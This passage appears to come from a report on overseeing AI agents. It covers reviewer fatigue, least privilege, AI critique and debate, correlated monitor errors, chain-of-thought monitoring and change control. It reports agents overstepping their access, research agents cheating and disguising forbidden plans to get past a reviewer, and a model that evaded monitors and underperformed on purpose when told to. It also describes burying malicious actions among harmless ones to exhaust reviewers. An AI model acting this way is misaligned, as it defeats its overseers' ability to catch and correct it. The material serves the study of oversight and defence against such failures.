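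Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents also weakens the skills it requires. Someone who mostly approves an agent's code gets less practice at writing code, and so gets worse at spotting the agent's mistakes. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge, who described this "irony of automation" in 1983. As a machine improves, its operator gets less practice but still has to take over in the rare cases the machine can't handle.

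Mitchell and colleagues also warn that careless approvals could affect later models. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success in training, the model may learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that tired people accept. They present this as a possible effect and have not measured it. Much of their other evidence comes from studies of chatbots and older kinds of automation. One study found weaker brain connectivity in people who used a chatbot to write essays, but this doesn't show how well anyone would review an agent's actions.

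### When more reviews catch less

When reviewers have limited attention, a company can make its agents more dangerous by asking people to approve more actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this with a simulation based on 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. He chose mostly hard cases, including disguised commands and harmless commands that look alarming. A language model gave the less obvious actions a risk score from 0 to 100, and simple rules scored the rest. The system then sent every action above a chosen threshold to a simulated reviewer.

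The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action after *n* reviews is

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

where *C* is the number of reviews that the person can do before tiring. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 reviews. The chance falls to 60 per cent by the 45th and to 20 per cent by the 65th, where it stays.

Turan then varied the threshold to find the share of actions that the system should send to the reviewer:

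| Reviews before tiring | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending a reviewer every action is worse than sending a selection, because harmless requests use up the reviewer's attention before a dangerous one arrives. Suppose a reviewer who looks at every action catches only 20 per cent of the dangerous ones. If software instead picks out a smaller group that contains 80 per cent of the dangerous actions, and the less tired reviewer catches 90 per cent of those, the total caught is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. Of all the dangerous actions, 20 per cent never reach the reviewer and the reviewer misses another 8 per cent. If the reviewer still catches 90 per cent of the dangerous actions they see,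 the smaller group only has to contain more than about 22 per cent of all dangerous actions to beat reviewing everything.

Asking for review less often is safer only if the software can tell dangerous actions from harmless ones, so that the actions it leaves out are mostly harmless. In Turan's model, even an exhausted reviewer catches a fifth of the dangerous actions they see, so if the software chose actions for review at random, every extra review would increase the expected number caught.

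An attacker can exploit fatigue too, by surrounding a malicious action with harmless ones that also need approval. In a simulation of a reviewer with a capacity of 25 reviews, adding 50 harmless actions gave the attacker a 40 per cent chance of success against a system that sent 88 per cent of routine actions to the reviewer, but the attack failed against a system that sent 26 per cent. With about 250 harmless actions, both systems did equally badly.

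Turan stresses that he assumed the decline in attention and did not measure it in people. The labels are also one person's judgement. When he had a language model label the actions in the roles of three different reviewers, the three sets of labels agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best shares of 64 to 72 per cent also don't apply to ordinary work, because two-thirds of the actions in his study were dangerous or needed approval. In normal use nearly all actions are harmless, so the best share is probably much lower.

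Anthropic's experiment supports the assumption that attention falls, but its testers did far worse than Turan's reviewer, who starts out perfect. If reviewers saw only a selected group of actions containing 80 per cent of the dangerous ones, and caught 17 per cent of those, they would catch about 14 per cent of all dangerous actions. If they reviewed everything at the late-session rate, they would catch 5 per cent. Better selection would therefore nearly triple the share caught, but reviewers would still miss most dangerous actions.

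### Keeping reviewers alert

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both how approval requests are presented and how reviewers work. An interface can make reviewers record their own judgement before it shows the agent's recommendation, or group related actions so that reviewers can judge them together. Employers can rotate reviewers between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and choose reviewers who gain nothing from approving the agent's actions.

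Employers can also plant known errors to test whether reviewers read what they approve. If a reviewer approves eight out of ten, the employer knows that the reviewer's other approvals are unreliable and can order a break or more training. But this is a form of workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that managers could use the results to judge performance. Planted errors also add to the reviewer's workload.

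Mitchell and colleagues disagree with the objection that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. They argue that a search engine only returns pages to read, while an agent's user has to authorise actions and follow a plan as it unfolds. They also think agents are changing too fast for habits to catch up. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users suggests some adaptation, but so many users have switched off approval requests that people may mostly be adapting by reviewing less.

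Better explanations of the agent's actions would help reviewers who read them, but would help tired reviewers less. Mitchell and colleagues note that a fluent but wrong explanation can make people more willing to accept a mistake.

### Does a human reviewer excuse a bad system?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, raised a more basic objection in 2022 after examining 41 policies that required people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argued that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it makes flawed systems look acceptable. Officials can adopt a doubtful algorithm because a person has the final say, and blame that person when it goes wrong. He wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before adopting the algorithm.

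Similarly, if an agent deletes a customer database, its owner could blame the employee who clicked "approve", even though Anthropic's experiment suggests that most people would have clicked it too.

Catching 14 per cent of dangerous actions prevents some harm if everything else stays the same, so defenders of human oversight can reply that a weak check is better than none. But if a company gives its agents wider powers because a reviewer is present, and the agents then attempt twice as many dangerous actions, 1.72 times as many (2 × 0.86) get through as would with narrower powers and no reviewer. Green's objection is strongest in cases like this, where a company takes the risk because it has oversight.

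Mitchell and colleagues agree that requiring a reviewer doesn't make the review effective, but they would keep the requirement and give reviewers better support. Their position is compatible with Green's demand for evidence. A company could plant errors and widen an agent's powers only if its reviewers catch enough of them.

The forum post applies a similar demand for evidence to Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. It argues that for every consequential action, a company should be able to show whether its system allowed the action, refused it or sent it to a person, and why. In a comment, Remy Wehrung objected that the company should first have to explain why it gave the agent its permissions. He compared approving every action in advance to reviewing every keystroke of a bank's employees. Henri Sirkkavaara, who promotes an open-source tool for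 such records, answered that banks do score every transaction automatically and send only a few to staff. The two positions are compatible, because a company can justify the permissions that limit an agent's actions and also keep records of the actions it takes.

### Reducing what people have to review

Under the principle of *least privilege*, an agent gets only the access its current task requires. The shop's agent has to read the old database and write to the new one. If it can't delete anything or send email, nobody has to review deletions or emails. In the example with 30,000 agents, cutting the reviewable actions from ten an hour to four would reduce the reviewers needed at any moment from 2,500 to 1,000.

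Claude Code already sorts actions in this way. It can read and search files without a check, because this changes nothing. When the automatic check is on, it can also edit files inside the user's project freely, since the user can examine and undo the edits with version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the check unless the user has allowed them in advance. The sorting isn't perfect, since an agent that reads a password may reveal it later.

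Somebody also has to work out what each task requires. If the limits are too tight, the agent keeps stopping, and users may grant it broad access to end the interruptions, as many Claude Code users have done.

*Traceable identity* means that each agent has its own credentials, which show who authorised it, for what purpose and until when. If a company's 30,000 agents share one account, the records show that the account deleted a file but not which agent did it or for whom. The company might have to shut down all 30,000 to stop the one responsible, whereas with separate credentials it can cut off only that agent.

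Identifying agents becomes more important when agents from different organisations interact. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, systems that several run under shared rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no common authority. An organisation can stop every agent in a system it governs alone. In the other two cases it can stop only its own agents, so it has to know whose agent is causing the problem.

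*Logging* records which tools an agent used, what it told them to do and what happened. A good log lets people review reversible actions afterwards instead of in advance, but it is of little use if nobody reads it. The agent must not be able to rewrite the log. One way to expose changes is to give each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code, so that an altered entry no longer matches the later codes. Logs can contain passwords and private data, so they need protection too.

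*Interruptibility* means that people can pause, redirect or stop an agent and the agent can't prevent this. Singapore's guidance recommends running the off switch on a separate system that the agent can't alter. Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can do damage, for example by leaving half the shop's records in each database, so the agent needs safe stopping points and a way to undo recent steps.

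Reid and colleagues warn that oversight can become saturated faster than people can intervene. Some pauses therefore have to be automatic. If the check blocks three of Claude Code's actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks a person. If nobody is present, the session ends.

### Agents at work inside AI companies

An AI company's own staff are usually the first to use its most capable agents. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines *internal deployment* as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. It notes that internal systems may have fewer safeguards than the public versions and more access to the company's code and computers. Like the essay on continuous supervision, it raises concerns about models that do AI research, especially any that secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend.

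The internal mistakes Anthropic has described are more ordinary, but some could have been expensive. When Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. During a long session, it tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs, and it had queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of processors. When asked to set up read-only access to billing records, it chose a role with full administrative control. The automatic check, which is the default for all of the company's internal use of Claude Code, stopped all three. Anthropic does not report how many similar actions got through.

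Least privilege would have made the billing mistake harmless, because the agent couldn't have granted administrative control even without a reviewer to stop it. Least privilege is harder to apply to agents that do AI research. An agent that manages training jobs has to be able to stop some of them, but the company can limit it to stopping jobs it started and require approval for the rest.

Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test a model for hidden goals before staff use it, and set rules on who may use it and for what. A dedicated team and an oversight board would enforce those rules through technical monitoring and human review. The company would also describe the model's abilities and safeguards to selected staff and the relevant government agencies before internal use begins, and prepare emergency plans with governments.

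An April 2025 paper found that governance of AI companies' internal use of their own models appeared to be absent. OpenAI has since introduced a safety review before employees use a model, and the new state laws require large developers to assess the risks of internal use. Neither ensures that anyone is watching when an agent makes a mistake overnight. A company can reduce that risk by limiting unattended agents to actions that staff can reverse the next day.

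Staff also have their own reasons to let an agent continue. A researcher whose agents save a week of work loses time by interrupting them, and may be the only person who understands the task well enough to notice a problem. This makes Mitchell and colleagues' advice to separate reviewers from those who benefit especially useful. The reviewer could belong to another team, with enough expertise to follow the work and the authority to stop it without asking the researcher's manager. The Hugging Face incident showed that the reviewer also needs a rule, agreed in advance, for when to stop the agents.

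## Using AI systems to supervise other AI systems

AI companies already use AI models to monitor other AI models. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, a Substack post by miclchen, describes how OpenAI supervised its internal coding agents in March 2026. GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed about 99.9 per cent of the agents' traffic, including their reasoning and tool use, within 30 minutes of each session ending. It passed only the problem cases to people.

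Companies automate supervision because AI systems produce more work than people can review, and some of it is too difficult for people to judge. Volume is the easier problem because a monitor only has to be about as good as a careful employee, and people can check it by reviewing a sample of its decisions.

Adding reviewers doesn't help if none of them can recognise the error. If ten independent reviewers each have a 30 per cent chance of noticing a flaw in a program, at least one will notice it 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). But if the flaw depends on mathematics that no reviewer knows, even ten thousand reviewers would miss it. A majority vote can even be less accurate than a single reviewer. If 101 independent reviewers are each right 40 per cent of the time, the majority will be right only about 2 per cent of the time. People also can't check an automated monitor by rereading its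 decisions if they can't tell which were right.

Researchers try to get around this by using the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very long number can be extremely hard, but anyone with a calculator can check a proposed pair. *What Is AI Safety?* points out that training by human feedback already depends on a similar difference, since people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one.

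### AI critique

In AI critique, one model produces an answer and another model, the critic, looks for mistakes in it. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, then checks the critic's objections and decides whether to accept the answer. If the answer is a computer program, the critic might supply an input that makes the program fail. The judge can run the program on that input even if the judge could not write the program or find the fault alone.

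Studies from 2022 and 2024 found that critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes invented flaws. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic also helps a weaker AI judge. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, all with answers a computer could verify. A stronger model wrote a solution and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison runs had no critic. The score gave equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge couldn't do well by approving everything.

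| Stronger model and judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 74% and 65% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 65% and 52% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | 68% and 59% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 63% and 13% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (logic) | 61% and 29% | +15.7 |

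The critic helped in three pairings, mainly by stopping the judge from approving wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked its criticism. In the two pairings without a clear benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge did much less checking when it had a critic. The benefit did not depend simply on how much better the stronger model was at solving problems, since that gap was wider in the second row than in the first.

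Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a company could test both conditions before relying on a critic. Letting the two sides rebut each other made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique gave most of the benefit, and the company could save money by skipping the rebuttals.

### Debate

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a method of supervision. Two equally capable models defend opposite answers to a question over several rounds, and each can point out the other's errors. A judge who couldn't have answered the question alone then picks a winner. If developers use the verdicts as rewards in training, the models learn to argue in ways that win. The method makes models more truthful only if a capable opponent can usually expose a false answer.

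Experiments on debate before 2025 gave mixed results. Debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, but had no consistent advantage over having the judge answer alone when everyone had the same information. Some of the benefit may have come from debaters supplying missing facts rather than from helping the judge understand a difficult argument.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on unfamiliar topics in science and technology, in experiments with 507 people. Each person chose between two opposing claims, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The share choosing the correct claim rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When people heard from a single AI adviser, which might be defending either claim, accuracy did not improve, going from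 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

The improvement is encouraging, but people were still wrong about 42 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a related claim that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that what people learned carried over. Combining several people's judgements in a weighted vote worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

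AI judges started from a much higher level and benefited less consistently from the debates. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that could have been due to chance. Panels of AI judges did not improve significantly even as the number of judges grew. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had reported a more favourable result for AI judges. After debates on claims about COVID-19, models imitating people of particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for human judges. The two studies used different topics and models, and neither shows that AI judges are generally better or worse at using a debate.

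The evidence against relying on one persuasive adviser is more consistent. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with a stronger adviser even when it argued for the wrong answer, so the judges' accuracy fell as the adviser improved.

Researchers have also begun to train models through debate. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues provided the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. In another 2026 study, training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

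### Breaking a task into parts

A person who can't judge a 500-page engineering report may still be able to check one of its calculations. Supervisors can therefore split a difficult task into smaller questions until each is easy enough to check, then combine the results. Iterated amplification, another proposal from 2018, uses this idea in training. A person answers a hard question by giving easier parts of it to several copies of an AI and combining their answers. Developers then train a new AI to produce the combined answer by itself, and use copies of it to help answer harder questions.

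Small mistakes in checking the parts can add up. A checker that wrongly rejects 1 per cent of correct steps would find fault with at least one step in 63 per cent of correct 100-step proofs (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A more lenient checker would reject fewer correct proofs but miss more real errors. Checking the parts separately can also miss a danger that comes only from combining them.

In an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used a version of this method to look for cheating by AI agents doing safety research. The agents' records were too long for a monitor to read at once, so the monitor read them in pieces, and Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each suspicious record in full. This process found cheating in 39 of 1,601 records. The experiment shows that software can review long records in this way, but not how much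 cheating the monitor missed, because nobody knew the true number.

### Training a strong model on weaker judgements

Developers can also have a weaker supervisor label a set of answers as good or bad, then train a stronger model directly on those labels. They hope the stronger model will learn the rule the supervisor was trying to apply and not the supervisor's mistakes.

Whether a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Suppose it labels 80 per cent of answers correctly. If its errors are random, they contain no pattern to learn, and the stronger model may become more accurate than its supervisor. But if the supervisor always approves wrong answers that sound confident, the stronger model may learn to sound confident. Research from 2023 showed that training a stronger model on a weaker model's labels can bring out abilities the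 weaker model lacks.

Chen and colleagues tried a related arrangement in 2026, in which Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best, with only about 2,400 examples, brought Opus to 65 per cent on an automated audit of ten kinds of misbehaviour. The version Anthropic released, after much more training, scored 72 per cent.

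This result is promising, but it is a mild test of weak supervision. Sonnet scored 156 and Opus 158 on an index of general capability, a much smaller gap than might exist between people and a far more capable AI. The early Opus had already received some safety training. Sonnet also chose its best data using the same kind of audit that produced the final score, so the result may partly reflect skill at passing that audit.

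### Automated safety researchers

In the main part of their August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could find ways to make other models safer. The ten problems they chose included deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong). For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them on a small open-weight model. Each test took about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents shared their results and could work for up to 48 hours.

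To check that the agents weren't just learning to pass particular tests, the researchers hid one test for each problem from them. The agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten problems. The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

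The design of the comparison favoured the agents because they could try a method, see the score and improve it, while the people could not revise an idea once they had submitted it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. The agents had a clearer advantage in cost, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and the people were paid $150.

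The 39 cases of cheating show why automated researchers need supervision too. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it made training data that imitated the test, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. None of the methods the researchers reported came from a cheating attempt.

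But the agents, the monitor that approved their code and the check that confirmed the suspected cheating all used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues say that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring. Their method also needs a problem that existing tests can measure. It would be much less reliable for a problem that nobody has thought to test for, or one where people can't recognise a good solution.

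### Measuring the gap between supervisor and supervised

If supervision fails when the supervised model becomes too capable, developers need to know how large a gap they can tolerate. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the gap with Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. If the supervisor's rating for a particular game is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, the supervisor's chance of winning is

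*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

A supervisor with the same rating as its opponent has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9 per cent of the time. Engels and colleagues took each model's general rating from a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They had models play four games and calculated separate ratings for each model as a supervisor and as an opponent. This let them estimate how performance in each role changes with general ability.

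They also considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so ten independent steps that each work 95 per cent of the time would all work only 60 per cent of the time. Using fewer steps would leave a larger gap in ability between the supervisor and the supervised model at each step. For each game, they calculated the best number of steps and the chance of overall success when the final model was 400 points above the original supervisor in general ability.

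| Game | Supervisor's task | Estimated success | What the game leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one player secretly working against the group | 13.5% | Groups with several hidden opponents |
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% | Debaters who work together to deceive the judge |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% | Attacks spread over several files |
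| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% | Whether the AI could carry out its plan |

Debate's 51.7 per cent success rate is almost no evidence of useful supervision, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50 per cent of the time. A player acting at random would almost never win the other games, so Debate's much higher rate does not show that it is safer.

In debates on one set of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained no advantage. In Backdoor Code, capability helped the attackers more than the supervisors. Stronger attackers succeeded mainly because more of their hidden code worked, and their working attacks were no harder to detect.

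These estimates don't give the probability that real supervision will fail. The researchers told the models to deceive, and a model that learned during training to deceive might behave differently. The researchers also assumed that each step of nested oversight was independent. In practice, if one supervisor misses a fault in the next, that fault could make the next supervisor more likely to miss the same fault in its successor.

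### When monitors share a blind spot

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 dangerous actions, and a company checks them with two monitors that each miss 10 per cent. One monitor reads the agent's actions and the other reads its reasoning. The chance that a dangerous action escapes both is

P(action monitor misses) × P(reasoning monitor misses, given that the action monitor missed)

An action monitor and a reasoning monitor might each miss 100 of 1,000 dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, both monitors miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, of the actions, which is ten. But if the reasoning monitor misses half of the actions that the action monitor missed, both miss 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 per cent, which is 50. Testing each monitor separately would not reveal the difference, because the reasoning monitor misses 100 actions in either case. In the second case, these are 50 of the 100 that the action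 monitor missed and 50 of the 900 that it caught.

The errors in this second case have a correlation of 0.44, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the monitors always fail together. This is close to what researchers have measured. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between the errors of nine AI judges was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

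effective judges = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this number above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions (5.1 per cent), compared with an expected total of fewer than one if their errors were independent.

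Studies of other subjects report similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often went to a wrong answer that many models shared. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical between people. By the same formula, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

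Monitors bought from different companies may still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, which suggests that mixing developers would help. But it also found that more accurate models shared more errors, so the problem may grow as models improve. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which looked at how models judge pairs of answers, found about as much correlation between models from different developers as between models from the same developer.

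A company might send a case to a person whenever its monitors disagree. This would catch some mistakes, but *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an error shared by every monitor produces no disagreement. The person would therefore never see the cases that all the monitors got wrong in the same way.

People can share blind spots with software too. In Anthropic's experiment on approving agents' commands, testers refused only about 5 per cent of the dangerous commands that the automatic check had allowed, well below their overall refusal rate. Some commands probably looked harmless to both the testers and the check. A company can measure this overlap by giving all its human and automated monitors the same planted examples of dangerous behaviour and counting how many they all miss.

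### Monitoring written reasoning

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can reveal a plan before the model acts on it and can show why the model did something. An agent that deletes a test file may have made a mistake or may be hiding a failure, and a monitor that sees only the deletion can't easily tell which. According to Gizmodo, researchers from OpenAI and elsewhere warned in 2025 that chain of thought was a valuable but "fragile" source of information.

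When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

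OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. It suggested that the model might therefore be able to evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. It also stressed that these results came largely from tests in which people had told Astra to hide its behaviour. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

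METR warned after testing Sol that a cleaner record can also mean that a model has learned to avoid detection. If the monitor caught half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's, it would raise half as many flags even if both models misbehaved equally often. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra respects restrictions better than Sol, so avoiding detection may not explain Astra's cleaner record.

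Part of the concern about Astra is that it uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same parts of a model repeatedly so that it can do more work internally before it writes anything. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until a model's reasoning was completely hidden. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable. A company acting alone would have less reason to keep a readable design if a competitor's hidden reasoning produced a better model.

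### How current methods could stop working

In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *Loss of Oversight*, a broader study of this problem by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues. They interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, universities and non-profit organisations, and reviewed existing research. *Loss of Oversight* concludes that the conditions that make current oversight possible are likely to erode unless developers take effective action.

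In the summary of *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, UK AISI says that existing oversight techniques largely work well on today's systems. Jordan Taylor, the report's lead author, gives his personal view in a separate post. He thinks people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately misbehave, for example by reading their reasoning or because the systems admit it, but that hidden problems the model itself is unaware of are usually much harder to find.

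The report identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. Models may do more of their reasoning internally, recognise tests more often, or store memories as numbers that people can't read. Agents may communicate in forms that people can't understand. These changes could happen together. Companies don't routinely measure many of the properties that oversight depends on, so some of the decline in oversight could go unnoticed.

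The experts disagreed about how serious several of these problems will be:

- Some expected hidden internal reasoning to replace written reasoning, and others did not. If it does, supervisors will lose one of their best sources of information.
- They disagreed about whether watching a model's actions, and blocking or reversing the suspicious ones, would be enough to prevent harm. If it isn't, developers need stronger evidence before release that the model itself is safe.
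- They also disagreed about how much to trust tests that tempt a model to misbehave, since the model may recognise the trap.
- Training models to be honest about their actions might produce lasting honesty, or it might affect only situations similar to those in training.

Taylor and colleagues recommend using several kinds of monitoring and keeping some of them out of training. A monitor kept out of training can help reveal whether a model has only learned to satisfy the other monitors, provided it doesn't share their weaknesses. They also recommend that developers state which properties their safety claims depend on and forecast whether those properties will last. For example, a safety case that relies on a model's reasoning being readable should stop counting as evidence when that reasoning becomes unreadable.

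Methods that examine a model's internal activity could replace some of what written reasoning now provides. Simple versions, such as the probes Anthropic uses to screen conversations, are already practical. Taylor and colleagues think more advanced versions are not yet mature enough to make up for losing other methods.

### Checking the AI supervisor

AI companies now use AI to run parts of their own safety testing. The Singapore Consensus on research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) warns that people may struggle to understand and verify these systems of oversight, and calls for research on how to do so. Adding another AI to check the supervising AI doesn't solve the problem, because somebody then has to check that one too.

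Staff can find a monitor's false alarms by reading the cases it flags, but not the dangerous cases it missed. To look for those, they could also read a random sample of the cases it cleared. But if one cleared case in 10,000 is dangerous, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing one, and staff might not recognise it.

Planted errors, like those used to test human reviewers, are more efficient. Researchers can add a hidden flaw to a working program and see whether the monitor finds it. They know where the flaw is, even if they would never have found it themselves. They can also instruct a capable model to attempt a forbidden task while the monitor watches, as OpenAI did with Astra. If the monitor catches 285 of 300 attempts, the company knows that the monitor misses about 5 per cent of similar attempts and can study the 15 failures.

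The result applies only to dangers similar to those in the test. People can plant only the kinds of error they can think of, and a model told to misbehave may not try as hard as one that learned to misbehave in training, or may go about it differently. A more capable model would invent a wider range of attacks, but the company would then depend on that model to try its best. For the most dangerous tasks, companies therefore also need least privilege, which means giving an AI system only the access its task requires, so that a mistake by the monitor can't lead directly to irreversible harm.

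## Supervising updates, modified copies and released weights

Safety test results apply only to the version tested. In ordinary software, a programmer can change how a program prints invoices and show that the password check still works. But in a model, the same weights help answer questions about poetry and about poisons, so training that improves one kind of answer can change another. Nobody can yet read the weights well enough to rule this out, so the developer has to repeat the tests on the new version.

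A system can also become more dangerous while its weights stay the same. A model that only writes text can describe a fraudulent payment, but with access to a bank account it can make one. The tests needed therefore depend on what changed.

| Change | What may be different | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Any ability or habit, and how well the monitors work | All of them, including tests of the monitors |
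| Changed instructions | How the model uses the abilities it has | Refusals and behaviour, with the new instructions in place |
| New tools | What the model can reach and alter | Agent tasks, permissions, the sandbox, and any dangerous ability that the tool might complete |
| Added memory | Behaviour over weeks, and what an attacker can plant | Long series of conversations, leaks between users, planted instructions |
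| Customer fine-tuning | Refusals and behaviour in one customer's copy | Refusals and behaviour of that copy, after a check of the training examples |
| Removed safeguards | Which abilities users can get at | Dangerous capabilities with the safeguards off, and checks on who has access |

Some monitors, such as Anthropic's linear probe, depend on the model's internal activity. Retraining the model changes that activity, so the same monitor score may no longer indicate the same danger.

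Even changing a model's instructions, which anyone with access can do in a minute, may weaken its safeguards. In OpenAI's tests after the Hugging Face incident, ChatGPT's normal instructions and harness could cut a model's attacks more than a hundredfold, and a developer who replaces them may lose much of that protection.

### A procedure for changes

Engineers use *change control* to stop untested changes from reaching users. Suppose a company's office assistant can draft emails, and the company wants to let it send them.

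Staff first record the change and the exact weights, instructions, tools, memory settings and filters before and after it. Without that record, they may be unable to work out later which change caused a problem, or to restore the old system.

They then classify the change by what it makes possible. The email tool may take only a few lines of code, but it would let the assistant send a customer list to a stranger, which nobody can undo. It therefore belongs in the class that gets the most testing. Sorting changes by the amount of code or training would put the tool in the wrong class and tempt staff to split a large change into small ones.

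The next step is to rerun the relevant tests on the complete system. Memory and email access may each be safe alone, but together they could let an attacker plant an instruction in a document on Monday that makes the assistant email private files to the attacker on Friday.

If the tests go well, the company first releases the new version to a small share of users. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, 1 per cent of users would have about a million conversations. A fault that affects one conversation in 100,000 would occur about ten times on the first day, and the company could stop the release before the other 99 per cent of users got the update. This works only if somebody is measuring the fault. A short trial also won't reveal harm that builds up over months, or misuse by people who aren't in the trial.

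Before the release, staff should agree on which measurements to watch, what level would make them withdraw the update, and who can order the withdrawal. They also need to keep the old version ready to run and practise switching back to it. Switching back doesn't reverse actions the updated system has already taken, such as sending an email, so the most consequential tools still need limits on what each action can do.

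### The GPT-4o update

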